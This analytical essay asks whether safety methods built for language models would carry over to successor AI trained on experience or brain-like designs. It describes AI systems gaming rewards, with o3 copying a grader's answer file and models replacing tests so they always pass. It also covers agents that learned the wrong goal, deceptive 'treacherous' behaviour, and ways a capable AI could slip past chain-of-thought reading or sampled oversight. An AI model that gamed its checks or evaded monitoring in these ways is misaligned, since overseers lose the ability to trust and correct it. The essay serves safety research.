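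The agent would then have to learn from the real world, which is slow and sometimes dangerous. The ant needed millions of steps just to learn to walk, and a beginner that acts at random can't safely practise surgery. Sutton's partial answer is that only one agent would need to go through this, and only once, because others could start as copies of it. This would make a long period of early learning more practical, but it doesn't explain how the first agent would get through it.

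Contact with people would help a great deal. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but its experience includes people. Javed similarly expects agents to encounter human culture and learn from it. An agent that learned to read and then read the books in a library would be relying on human data, even though nobody had trained it to predict the next word.

### Starting from a language model

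In the mixed approach, reinforcement learning begins with a network that has already learned from human text. One example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton cite as an early sign of the transition to experience. DeepMind combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and rewarded the system for proofs that a checking program accepted. AlphaProof generated about a thousand formal proofs for each human-written one it started with.

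That ratio supports their claim that experience can become the larger source of data, but it doesn't show that the human data was unnecessary. The language model gave AlphaProof a chance of finding some proofs early on, which is the benefit of imitation that Patel described. People also invented the formal language and translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad questions into it by hand. No comparison shows how well AlphaProof would have done without the human proofs or the pretrained network.

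In a more recent case, the code editor Cursor has a model that suggests what a programmer might type next and keeps learning after release. Javed says the company collects data from thousands or even millions of users and updates the model's weights in large batches. He counts this as continual learning but thinks it is inefficient. A programmer who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data, and most jobs don't produce that much data. He says updating the model after every example would destroy what it has already learned.

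In the same interview, Javed said that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, but that he objects to models that stop learning afterwards. Sutton agreed that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", though he thinks researchers who value prior knowledge have tended to neglect learning. The two therefore disagree with people who would start from a language model much less than Sutton's phrase "dead end" suggests. Javed still expects the big laboratories to avoid the algorithms he favours, because adopting them would probably make results worse before making them better, and companies with a product to sell can't easily accept that.

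## The record of language models and the forecasts of experts

As long as language models keep improving, laboratories can avoid an algorithm that makes results worse at first. LeCun, Sutton, Byrnes and François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, have all predicted where that improvement will end. Most of these predictions have no dates, so nobody can score them, but five are specific enough to compare with events.

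| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong within about a year |
| Byrnes, April 2023 | No "transformative AI" in 2023, and probably none in 2024 | Right |
| Chollet, December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 model might score under 30 per cent on the next ARC test | Right; it scored about 3 per cent |
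| LeCun, January 2025 | In three to five years, nobody sensible would build an AI system around a language model | Not due until 2028 at the earliest |
| Silver and Sutton, April 2025 | A transition to learning from experience was imminent | Partly right |

LeCun made the first prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast, arguing that no text explains something so obvious and that even a far larger model would fail. Text-only versions of ChatGPT soon answered the question correctly, contrary to his prediction, though one question is a poor test of physical understanding and this one may have entered the training data once people discussed it online. He made the later prediction at Davos. It was about the "central component of an AI system", according to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025), so it allows for language models as minor parts.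 Nearly two years later, they are still the central component of the leading products.

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) defended people who, like him, think language models will plateau before they become transformative, meaning before they radically change the world. He was right that transformative AI would not arrive by 2024, but he deserves little credit because few people expected it by then. In June 2026 he added a note regretting the word "plateau". He wrote that chess programs keep getting better at chess, but a chess program would stay at 50 per cent on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. He now predicts that language models will always be bad at certain important things, however good they become at others.

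In February 2026, Byrnes told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he had never had a strong view of how far language models would get, but that if forced to guess, he would have predicted less progress than they have made. His new prediction is harder to refute than the old one, because he can move each new ability to the chess half of the test.

Chollet made his forecast just after o3 had done surprisingly well on the first ARC test. The forecast held by a wide margin, although OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one he had seen. Silver and Sutton were right that reinforcement learning would play a larger part in training, but companies added it to language models, which still learn by imitation first.

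### Scores on reasoning tests and long tasks

Chollet's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input.

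This counts against the view that a language model cannot learn an unfamiliar task while in use. It counts less against Byrnes's view, because the games are short and he is talking about learning that builds up over months or years.

Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was just as fast. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but these corrections could hardly account for most of the rise.

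METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this "time horizon" at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The measurements therefore show no plateau up to early 2026, but they provide little evidence about the months since. The tasks also come mostly from software work, and an employer could not leave a model unsupervised if it succeeded only half the time.

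### New mathematics

In October 2025, a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. Early in 2026, mathematicians tried AI systems on a set of research problems called First Proof, and Scientific American described the results as lukewarm. OpenAI announced ten more impressive results in August, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used other people's recent ideas without proper credit.

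A much larger claim came on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question open for roughly 90 years. The company said its agents took about 88 hours. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, described a dispute over how original the work was. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on related problems and putting their drafts into an OpenAI coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those drafts and said he got no answer. OpenAI has denied using their ideas.

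On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI chose the results it thought significant. The company didn't publish the problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of problems those were.

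Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results of OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts came with a proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

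A proof that passes Lean's checks is very unlikely to contain a logical error, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof differs from the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked a later result about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. He found that the Lean statement was a correct but weaker version of the main theorem. He also calculated that, on any input that fits in a computer's memory, the new algorithm would be no better than trying every possibility.

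Human understanding is further behind. On 7 October, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in his field of computational complexity, had a Lean certificate. But apparently people still understood almost none of the new proofs.

### Do the proofs go beyond imitation?

Byrnes had told Shapira that language models do worse the further a task is from anything in their training data. The October results are hard to reconcile with this claim unless "similar to the training data" covers nearly all of mathematics. Shapira had already complained that "similar" was becoming too broad to be useful, since every proof applies the same few rules of logic.

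However, Byrnes also made a narrower claim. He accepted that a model might invent a new mathematical concept, but doubted that it could build on the concept for months without changes to its weights.

One of the largest results fits this view. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). He thinks a solution to the other half of the problem, where no such groundwork exists, is probably still far off.

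Matrix multiplication provides some evidence on the other side. The number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as a power of n. That power is 3 for the schoolbook method, and by 2024 researchers had lowered it to about 2.371. One of the October manuscripts claimed 2.25. According to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), OpenAI published a proof in November that no method can do better, although its Lean version covers only methods without division. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* adds that several of the new results use a common framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers that generalise matrices.

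If the model developed that framework and then kept building on it, it did some of what Byrnes doubts language models can do. Outsiders can't tell how much without knowing whether people chose the direction and whether OpenAI retrained the model on its own results. According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November, so more than one model seems to have this ability. But mathematical proofs can be checked exactly, and proving theorems is far from building a civilisation, which Byrnes doubts language models could do alone.

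### Work that still needs people

Language models have done less well at research without an exact checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model did about as well on one question. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models have since been released. Still, the agents failed at the part of research that matters most for the idea that language models will discover their own replacement.

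Language models also often need human help with long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" for tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Byrnes offers a more direct test of the gap. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a complicated and unusual programming language and put none of it online, he would use it better than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anyone could run a smaller version of this test with a private language and a few weeks of work. Byrnes also warns against judging language models by their programming, because companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and training environments, much of it aimed at that skill.

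### Why both sides claim this record

The best models learn first by imitation and then by extensive reinforcement learning. People who expect language models to reach AGI count all the resulting progress as evidence for their view, since a language model with more post-training is still a language model. Silver and Sutton can cite the same progress as evidence for learning from experience, because a model trained on automatic checks of its answers is learning from the measured consequences of its own actions. The largest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy to make.

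Commenters on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay had the same disagreement. One thought that current AIs "are no longer LLMs". Another pointed out that models already learn continually during reinforcement learning, and that this has not led to runaway self-improvement. Byrnes still thinks that models get most of their ability from imitation, and he sees their successes as showing how far imitation can go with enormous training data.

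The record is strong evidence against an early plateau, but it does not establish which kind of learning prevented one. Developers could help settle this by publishing how well a leading model performs with either its pretraining or its reinforcement learning removed. Byrnes made a more useful commitment when Shapira defined AGI as AI that takes over 80 per cent of today's salaried jobs: he bet, without much confidence, that this would not happen within a few years.

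### What experts expect

In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Seventy-six per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. This agrees with LeCun's claim about "just scaling up" language models. But respondents may have differed over whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning, and they were not asked whether language models would form part of a successful approach. They also answered before the results of 2026.

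In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts when they expected AGI. It used a demanding definition, under which AI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in 2047. These dates leave out the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100, so the year by which it becomes more likely than not is later.

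The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The forecast dates are compatible with a long wait for a new method, but also with steady improvement in language models judged by a strict definition. Neither survey had respondents choose among LeCun's, Sutton's and Byrnes's alternatives.

### Estimating the wait for a new method

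Alexander's estimate, based on Lindy's law, uses no expert opinion and no theory of intelligence. Suppose a paradigm is T years old, and let u be the fraction of its reign that has already passed. If nothing suggests that we are near the beginning or the end, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The whole reign lasts T/u years, so the remaining wait is T/u − T. That is at most t years when u is at least T/(T + t), which gives

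P(wait ≤ t) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(t + T).

With T = 9 for the transformer, this gives Alexander's 25 per cent chance within three years. The table also covers longer waits and older advances.

| Most recent advance of the size needed | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
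| Multi-layer neural network, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses the first two rows to argue that a new paradigm might arrive about as soon as believers in language models expect AGI. The third row applies his method to an earlier landmark on his list and shows how much the estimate depends on which past advance one picks. LeCun's world models keep deep learning, so one of the first two rows seems fair for them. Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm may lie outside deep learning, which makes the longer waits harder to dismiss. But Alexander's list also includes a 2024 advance, training models to reason at length before answering. If an advance of that size were enough, there would be a 25 per cent chance of one within eight months.

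The formula also assumes that the next big advance will lead to AGI. If only half of such advances would, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and leads to AGI falls to 12.5 per cent. The formula also assumes a constant rate of discovery. Alexander expects discoveries to get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, but he notes that the number of researchers has grown enormously and AI may soon help them. He therefore thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the formula suggests.

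A new method would also need time to develop after its discovery. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander answers that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the necessary computers now exist. This answer is reasonable for a method that runs well on the same chips, but less reasonable for a robot that must gather its own experience in real time. The estimate also doesn't show that a replacement is close, since the first row gives an even chance of waiting more than nine years.

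### Whether the trends would survive a new paradigm

Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on the formula. New paradigms have tended to take over when more computation stopped improving the results of the old ones. As long as language models still improve with more computation, he argues, laboratories will not risk switching. If progress stops, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, and then further scaling from about where language models left off. Extrapolating from language models would therefore be the best way to forecast AI progress even if something else eventually replaced them.

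The weakest step in the argument is its timescale of a few months. The current proposals have worked mostly in tabletop tasks, mazes and games, so laboratories might find that none of them is ready. A system that learned without human data would also start out far less capable than the language models it was meant to replace.

The trend could break upwards instead. Byrnes expects the brain-like AI he predicts to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within about two years. A reader of Alexander's essay gave an example that makes such a jump easier to imagine. A worker who needs five or ten demonstrations to learn a task is useful, but nobody would employ an AI that learns a hundred times more slowly and needs 500 to 1,000. The AI would still be unsellable after becoming ten times more efficient, but another tenfold improvement would bring it level with the worker.

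## Arguments that safety work on language models will not carry over

If a new kind of AI arrived as suddenly as Byrnes expects, its developers would have little time to invent safety methods and would have to use existing ones. Most of these come from work on language models, and Byrnes argues that few would carry over, because they depend on properties of language models that the new systems would lack.

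### Imitation and reward

Byrnes accepts that today's language models mostly behave well. In February 2026, Liron Shapira told him that using Claude Code had made him slightly less worried, because the agent works for a while and then stops to wait for the next instruction. Byrnes, asked to pick a number, still put the chance of doom from AI at 90 per cent. He explains why the models' good behaviour doesn't reassure him in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Taken together, his argument runs:

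1. An AI that does something difficult, such as building a company, cannot be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people, or it searches for actions that bring about what its objective favours.
3. An AI that imitates people copies their ordinary decency along with their skills.
4. An AI that searches will use any action that serves its objective, including deceit, unless its designers prevent this, and nobody knows how to do so.
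5. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence will have to get its abilities from search.
6. Therefore a superintelligence will be ruthless by default, and the good behaviour of language models is no evidence against this.

Byrnes calls the search in premise 2 consequentialism. It includes both reinforcement learning and planning with a world model.

Premise 3 depends on the unusual way pretraining turns what people wrote directly into what the network writes. Byrnes argues that brains have no such mechanism, because hearing a word changes what a person expects to hear, while saying it requires separate commands to the mouth. People imitate others when they want to. For example, someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does it.

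Byrnes illustrates premise 4 with a man called Ahmed, who is queueing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and will queue if it wants ice cream, but it does not gain any desire to do what Ahmed does. A reward-driven AI could similarly learn exactly how kind people behave and use that knowledge only when acting kindly brings reward. Byrnes expects a rule such as "it's bad to lie" to turn into "it's bad to get caught lying" in such a system.

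One reader asked how Byrnes knows that there are only two explanations. Another answered that these are the only methods that have worked in decades of trying, but that doesn't rule out a mixture. People also fit the argument awkwardly. By Byrnes's own account, they get their abilities from reward and planning, yet most aren't ruthless, because their innate reward function gives them social motives. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that nobody yet knows how to write such a reward function for an AI, and research could change that.

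### How much of a language model comes from imitation

Reinforcement learning already shapes the leading language models, so they may differ from reward-driven agents only in degree. Byrnes, however, estimates that imitation explains 99 per cent of a language model's competent behaviour. He illustrates this with partly invented figures for the chance that a model correctly proves a difficult theorem.

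| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning from checked answers | 30% |

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and everything afterwards multiplies it by 300. Even in his own example, then, pretraining accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, a little less than 99 per cent.

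A commenter on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* objected to this way of counting. The commenter argued that much of what pretraining adds is facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for. Goals and habits of reasoning take up far less information but matter much more for safety, and a small amount of reinforcement learning could change them. Byrnes replied that pretraining supplies goals too. A text predictor may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model has tools, such continuations become humanlike goal-directed actions. But he agreed that it was reasonable to be unsure what heavier reinforcement learning would produce.

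Byrnes does expect training on checked answers to make language models more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose 60 per cent of a pretrained network's behaviour is lastingly decent, 2 per cent is treacherous, meaning decent only until a chance for betrayal comes along, and the rest is rude or incoherent. Training on human ratings removes the rude and incoherent behaviour but keeps the treacherous kind, which looks decent to a rater. The behaviour is then about 97 per cent decent and 3 per cent treacherous. Training on checked answers then rewards whatever succeeds, and Byrnes thinks this increases the treacherous share. His evidence is partly reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones. He doesn't know whether developers could avoid the trade-off completely.

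His argument is therefore about where an AI's abilities come from, whatever its network design. He thinks that if language models did reach AGI, they would probably get there by losing the properties that make them fairly safe today. We should then learn more about the brain-like AGI he describes from safety research on models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning than from research on early chat assistants.

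### Whether good character would survive continual learning

Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked why a language model could not keep its human-like character while learning far beyond its training data. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world and must build up new sciences, as humanity did. The models need some way to decide which new ideas to train into their weights. He thinks errors will build up if they keep whatever seems right, and that only success at some objective can correct those errors. In his view, training toward that objective for centuries would dilute the influence of pretraining until almost none was left.

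One commenter thought it more than 50 per cent likely that such systems would stay nice if developers kept training them for good character throughout. The commenter argued that people, too, interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes replied that character training works because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually go on to be honest. If everyone who made that promise in the training text had immediately lied, teaching a model to make it would produce lies. He therefore saw less reason to expect character training to work as the weights drift from their pretrained state.

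This explains why character training might fail, but not how quickly. Nobody has built the system they were discussing.

### What each safety method relies on

The same question applies to particular safety methods. Each method in the table depends on a property of current language models that a successor might not have.

| Method | What it relies on | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on instructions and human ratings | A network that already behaves like a person | There is no decent behaviour to select, and strong training teaches the agent to exploit the ratings |
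| Reading the chain of thought | Reasoning in human language | Overseers have to decode the reasoning first |
| Testing before release | Fixed weights | The system can gain abilities or change its goals after passing |
| Interpretability (studying a network's internal workings) | A network that stays still | Findings go out of date |
| Rules based on data-centre computing power | Expensive training | Small groups can train dangerous systems unnoticed |
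| Learning from incidents | Gradual deployment | The first serious incident may involve a superintelligence |
| AI help with safety research | Useful AI before dangerous AI | Help arrives too late, or from systems nobody can trust |

### Training on human ratings

When developers train a language model on human ratings, they usually maximise something like

E[r(y)] − β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π₀).

Here r(y) is the score that a rating model, trained on people's judgements, gives to an answer y. The network in training is π_θ, and π₀ is the same network before this stage. The second term penalizes moving away from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. Since π₀ already produces human-like text, the penalty keeps the model's answers sensible while the ratings make them more helpful.

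An agent that starts from random weights has no such π₀, and it would be useless if kept close to its starting point. Its developers would need much stronger optimisation, which tends to find outputs that fool the rating model. When this happens in a language model, the result is harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" repeated. But Byrnes expects a brain-like agent to remain highly capable while pursuing something its designers never intended.

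Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whose views Byrnes had summarised, disagreed in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*. He thinks that training on human ratings, interpretability and control (measures that should keep an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to) could all carry over easily. He also expects developers to use a language model as a component of any new system, which would give the system a human-like starting point after all. Developers have an obvious commercial reason to include one in early versions, but it is less clear how much human-like behaviour would remain in a later system that had learned most of its abilities from reward.

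Research on reward hacking has a better chance of carrying over, because the problem is older than language models. One program learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Researchers have also studied coding tasks in which a model can earn full marks by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. Byrnes complains that people stopped worrying about AI taking instructions too literally once ChatGPT showed it could understand what they meant. He expects the problem to return, because a brain-like agent's goals would come from a reward function written in code.

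### Reading a system's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can search this chain of thought for signs of deception. Overseers can follow the reasoning because the model learned during pretraining to use words as people do.

Byrnes takes the readability of language models' written reasoning as evidence that reinforcement learning has not transformed them. In his analogy, a teenager in her first number theory class couldn't understand the notes she would write many years later, after learning advanced mathematics. An agent that had developed its own ideas over a similar period might also write notes that people couldn't follow. LeCun's world models predict encodings, so they don't reason in words. Overseers could still see the sequence of actions the planner chose, but they would need some way to translate the outcome it predicted.

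Reading a model's chain of thought is already an imperfect way to learn how it reached an answer. A commenter on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* pointed out that a chain of thought can be readable and still leave things out, use words with changed meanings or misrepresent what led to the answer. The method could therefore become less useful even if nothing replaces language models.

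### Studying a system that keeps learning

A test before release can show that a system is unable to do something dangerous, such as design a weapon, but a system that keeps learning may work out how to do it after release. Its goals can change too. Byrnes writes that a brain-like AGI "becomes a different AGI as you run it", so any good intentions it has when developers test it may not last.

Interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers can return a language model to exactly the same state and repeat an experiment thousands of times. But Byrnes has argued that even reading the morning newspaper would change a brain-like AGI's weights, so earlier results about it might no longer hold.

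Developers could still save and study a copy of the weights, though their findings would apply to the copy and not the agent in use. They could also repeat the tests at regular intervals. Whether this would be enough depends on how quickly the agent changes. Sutton's proposed remedy for forgetting, which keeps most weights nearly fixed, might also make such an agent easier to monitor. Much of the practical knowledge behind today's tests, such as how to design them and give outside evaluators access, doesn't depend on fixed weights.

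Continual learning would also make goal misgeneralisation less of a concern. This happens when an agent learns a goal that agrees with its reward in training but leads to different behaviour in new situations. If the agent's weights are fixed, nothing corrects the mistake after release, whereas a continual learner gets a reward for each new action and adjusts. Byrnes sees two exceptions. The action may be irreversible, such as the agent editing its own reward function, so that the correction comes too late. The agent may also deliberately avoid the experience that would correct it, as people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Research on goal misgeneralisation would be most likely to carry over if it concentrated on these cases.

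Some researchers hope to use a weaker, trusted AI to supervise a stronger one by checking a small sample of its decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Byrnes imagines that the stronger AI has spent six months planning a company. Each decision depends on everything the AI has learned about the business, so the supervisor can't judge one without learning much of the same material. That would take almost as much work as repeating the project, and the new ideas might change the supervisor's goals. Human auditors check companies without having run them, which suggests that he exaggerates the difficulty. But auditors rely on records that other people can understand, and an AI with unfamiliar concepts might not keep such records.

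### Cheap training and a sudden arrival

Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power depend on dangerous systems needing large data centres. If Byrnes is right that something like one gaming GPU would be enough, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says it would then be only slightly useful for governments to know what every large data centre was running.

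He sees little hope of regulating the research itself, which consists largely of small experiments that people publish online. The United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but by his account the restrictions failed to stop it from spreading, and the courts found them unconstitutional. He also worries that public campaigns against language models could help the researchers trying to replace them.

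These conclusions depend on the hardware estimate, which is one of the weaker parts of his case. If the first dangerous version needed a large cluster, as Greenblatt expects, rules on computing power would apply to it, though perhaps not to cheaper versions that followed. Other policies don't depend on the cost of training. Byrnes thinks governments could help a little by confirming that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, and perhaps by changing liability law.

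People can learn from incidents only if they use weaker systems before stronger ones exist, and Byrnes doubts that they will. He expects the new AI to look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence. Training would be cheap, so developers wouldn't need early revenue to fund it, and their engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing a weak version for customers. The first superintelligence might therefore appear while developers were still testing it, in a world much like today's.

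Greenblatt thinks weaker versions would come first. Byrnes answers that even five years of widely used, mediocre AGI would not protect the world from a far more capable system. That may be true, but his answer leaves out what people could learn in those five years. Safety researchers could study a system of the right kind, and governments would have seen some of its failures.

### Help from AI

Many safety researchers hope that AI will do much of their work before it becomes too dangerous. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would become too dangerous first. He argues that by the time such a system could contribute to safety research, it could much more easily invent superintelligence, which would take only a little more trial and error. Making superintelligence safe would require new concepts and foreseeing problems nobody had yet met. People would also have to judge the system's proposals, and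 they have often been impressed by wrong ideas about AI safety.

Language models could help with safety research before the new systems arrive. Byrnes welcomes this but expects them to remain tools rather than become independent researchers. Their mathematical results in autumn 2026 suggest that he underestimates them on problems whose answers can be checked exactly. But no program can check whether a reward function would make an AI kind. Language models could build simulations or prove theorems for safety researchers, who would still have to decide whether these represented the real problem.

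### Language models that learn and remember

Seth Herd spent 23 years in a laboratory that modelled brain function before he moved into AI safety. He thinks there is a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the first AI able to take control from people will be an advanced language model with better memory, continual learning, and an improved ability to plan and to notice its own mistakes. Such a system would begin with human-like behaviour and then change through experience.

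Herd thinks that most safety researchers either study current models or develop theories about idealised agents, and that too few prepare for this intermediate case. He suggests, for example, having a separate copy of the model review an agent's plans before the agent carries them out. He also studies whether a system's goals would stay the same as it learned more and reasoned about what those goals implied.

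If he is right, several rows of the table would still apply in part. Training on human ratings would be applied to a human-like network, and the system would probably reason in language, at least at first. But its weights or memories would keep changing, so a single test before release would not be enough. He also hopes that such systems will learn badly before they learn well, so that people can see the danger while they can still respond.

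In 2023 Herd expected developers to turn language models into useful agents quickly by adding memory and planning software. He now says he was largely wrong about the speed and the order of events, but right that step-by-step reasoning would be important. He accepts that Byrnes's brain-like AGI could still overtake language models. If it did, his work on whether goals stay stable would still apply, because both kinds of system would keep learning, but methods that assume a human-like starting point would not.

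### LeCun's opposite reason

LeCun also gives reasons to think that safety work on language models will lose its value. Unlike Byrnes, who thinks current models are safer than what will replace them, LeCun regards their main risks as defects that only a major redesign could remove. If he is right, developers who train language models to make fewer false statements or to resist manipulation are working on systems they will eventually discard.

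LeCun's conclusion depends on the claim that such defects can't be fixed, and the argument from compounding errors is too weak to establish that. His proposed design would also not remove every risk. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* counts planning with a world model as a form of consequentialism, so for Byrnes, LeCun's system is an example of the danger. A planner that minimises a cost function can exploit a mistake in it, much as the Tetris program exploited its reward. Research on reward hacking would therefore be useful for LeCun's systems too, even if he is right about all the flaws of language models.

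## Experiments that bear on whether safety findings carry over

Researchers can't test safety methods on AI that doesn't exist yet, but they can compare existing systems. Agents that learned games by reinforcement learning, without any human text, are the existing systems most similar to the AI that Byrnes and Sutton expect. If a failure occurs in both these agents and language models, or a safety method works in both, it is more likely to carry over to whatever AI comes next.

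### Learning the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, a character has to reach a coin while dodging enemies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills, but it seemed to have learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

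An agent heading for the end of a level will also hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. In one, the agent used keys to open chests and earned points only for opening them. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

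Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But designers can vary the coin's position only if they realise that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level. The agents had also stopped learning before the test, so the results may not apply to an agent that keeps learning.

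### Reward hacking in language models

Language models also hack their rewards, as the Tetris-playing program did. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records, but it found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them.

Two of the models, both from DeepSeek, shared a network design and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on worked examples, exploited shortcuts 0.6 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 per cent of the time. This is what Byrnes would predict, although the models' post-training differed in other ways. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, since Anthropic also uses it and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited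 no shortcuts. But Thaman found that models with rates near zero exploited shortcuts more often when the tasks got harder.

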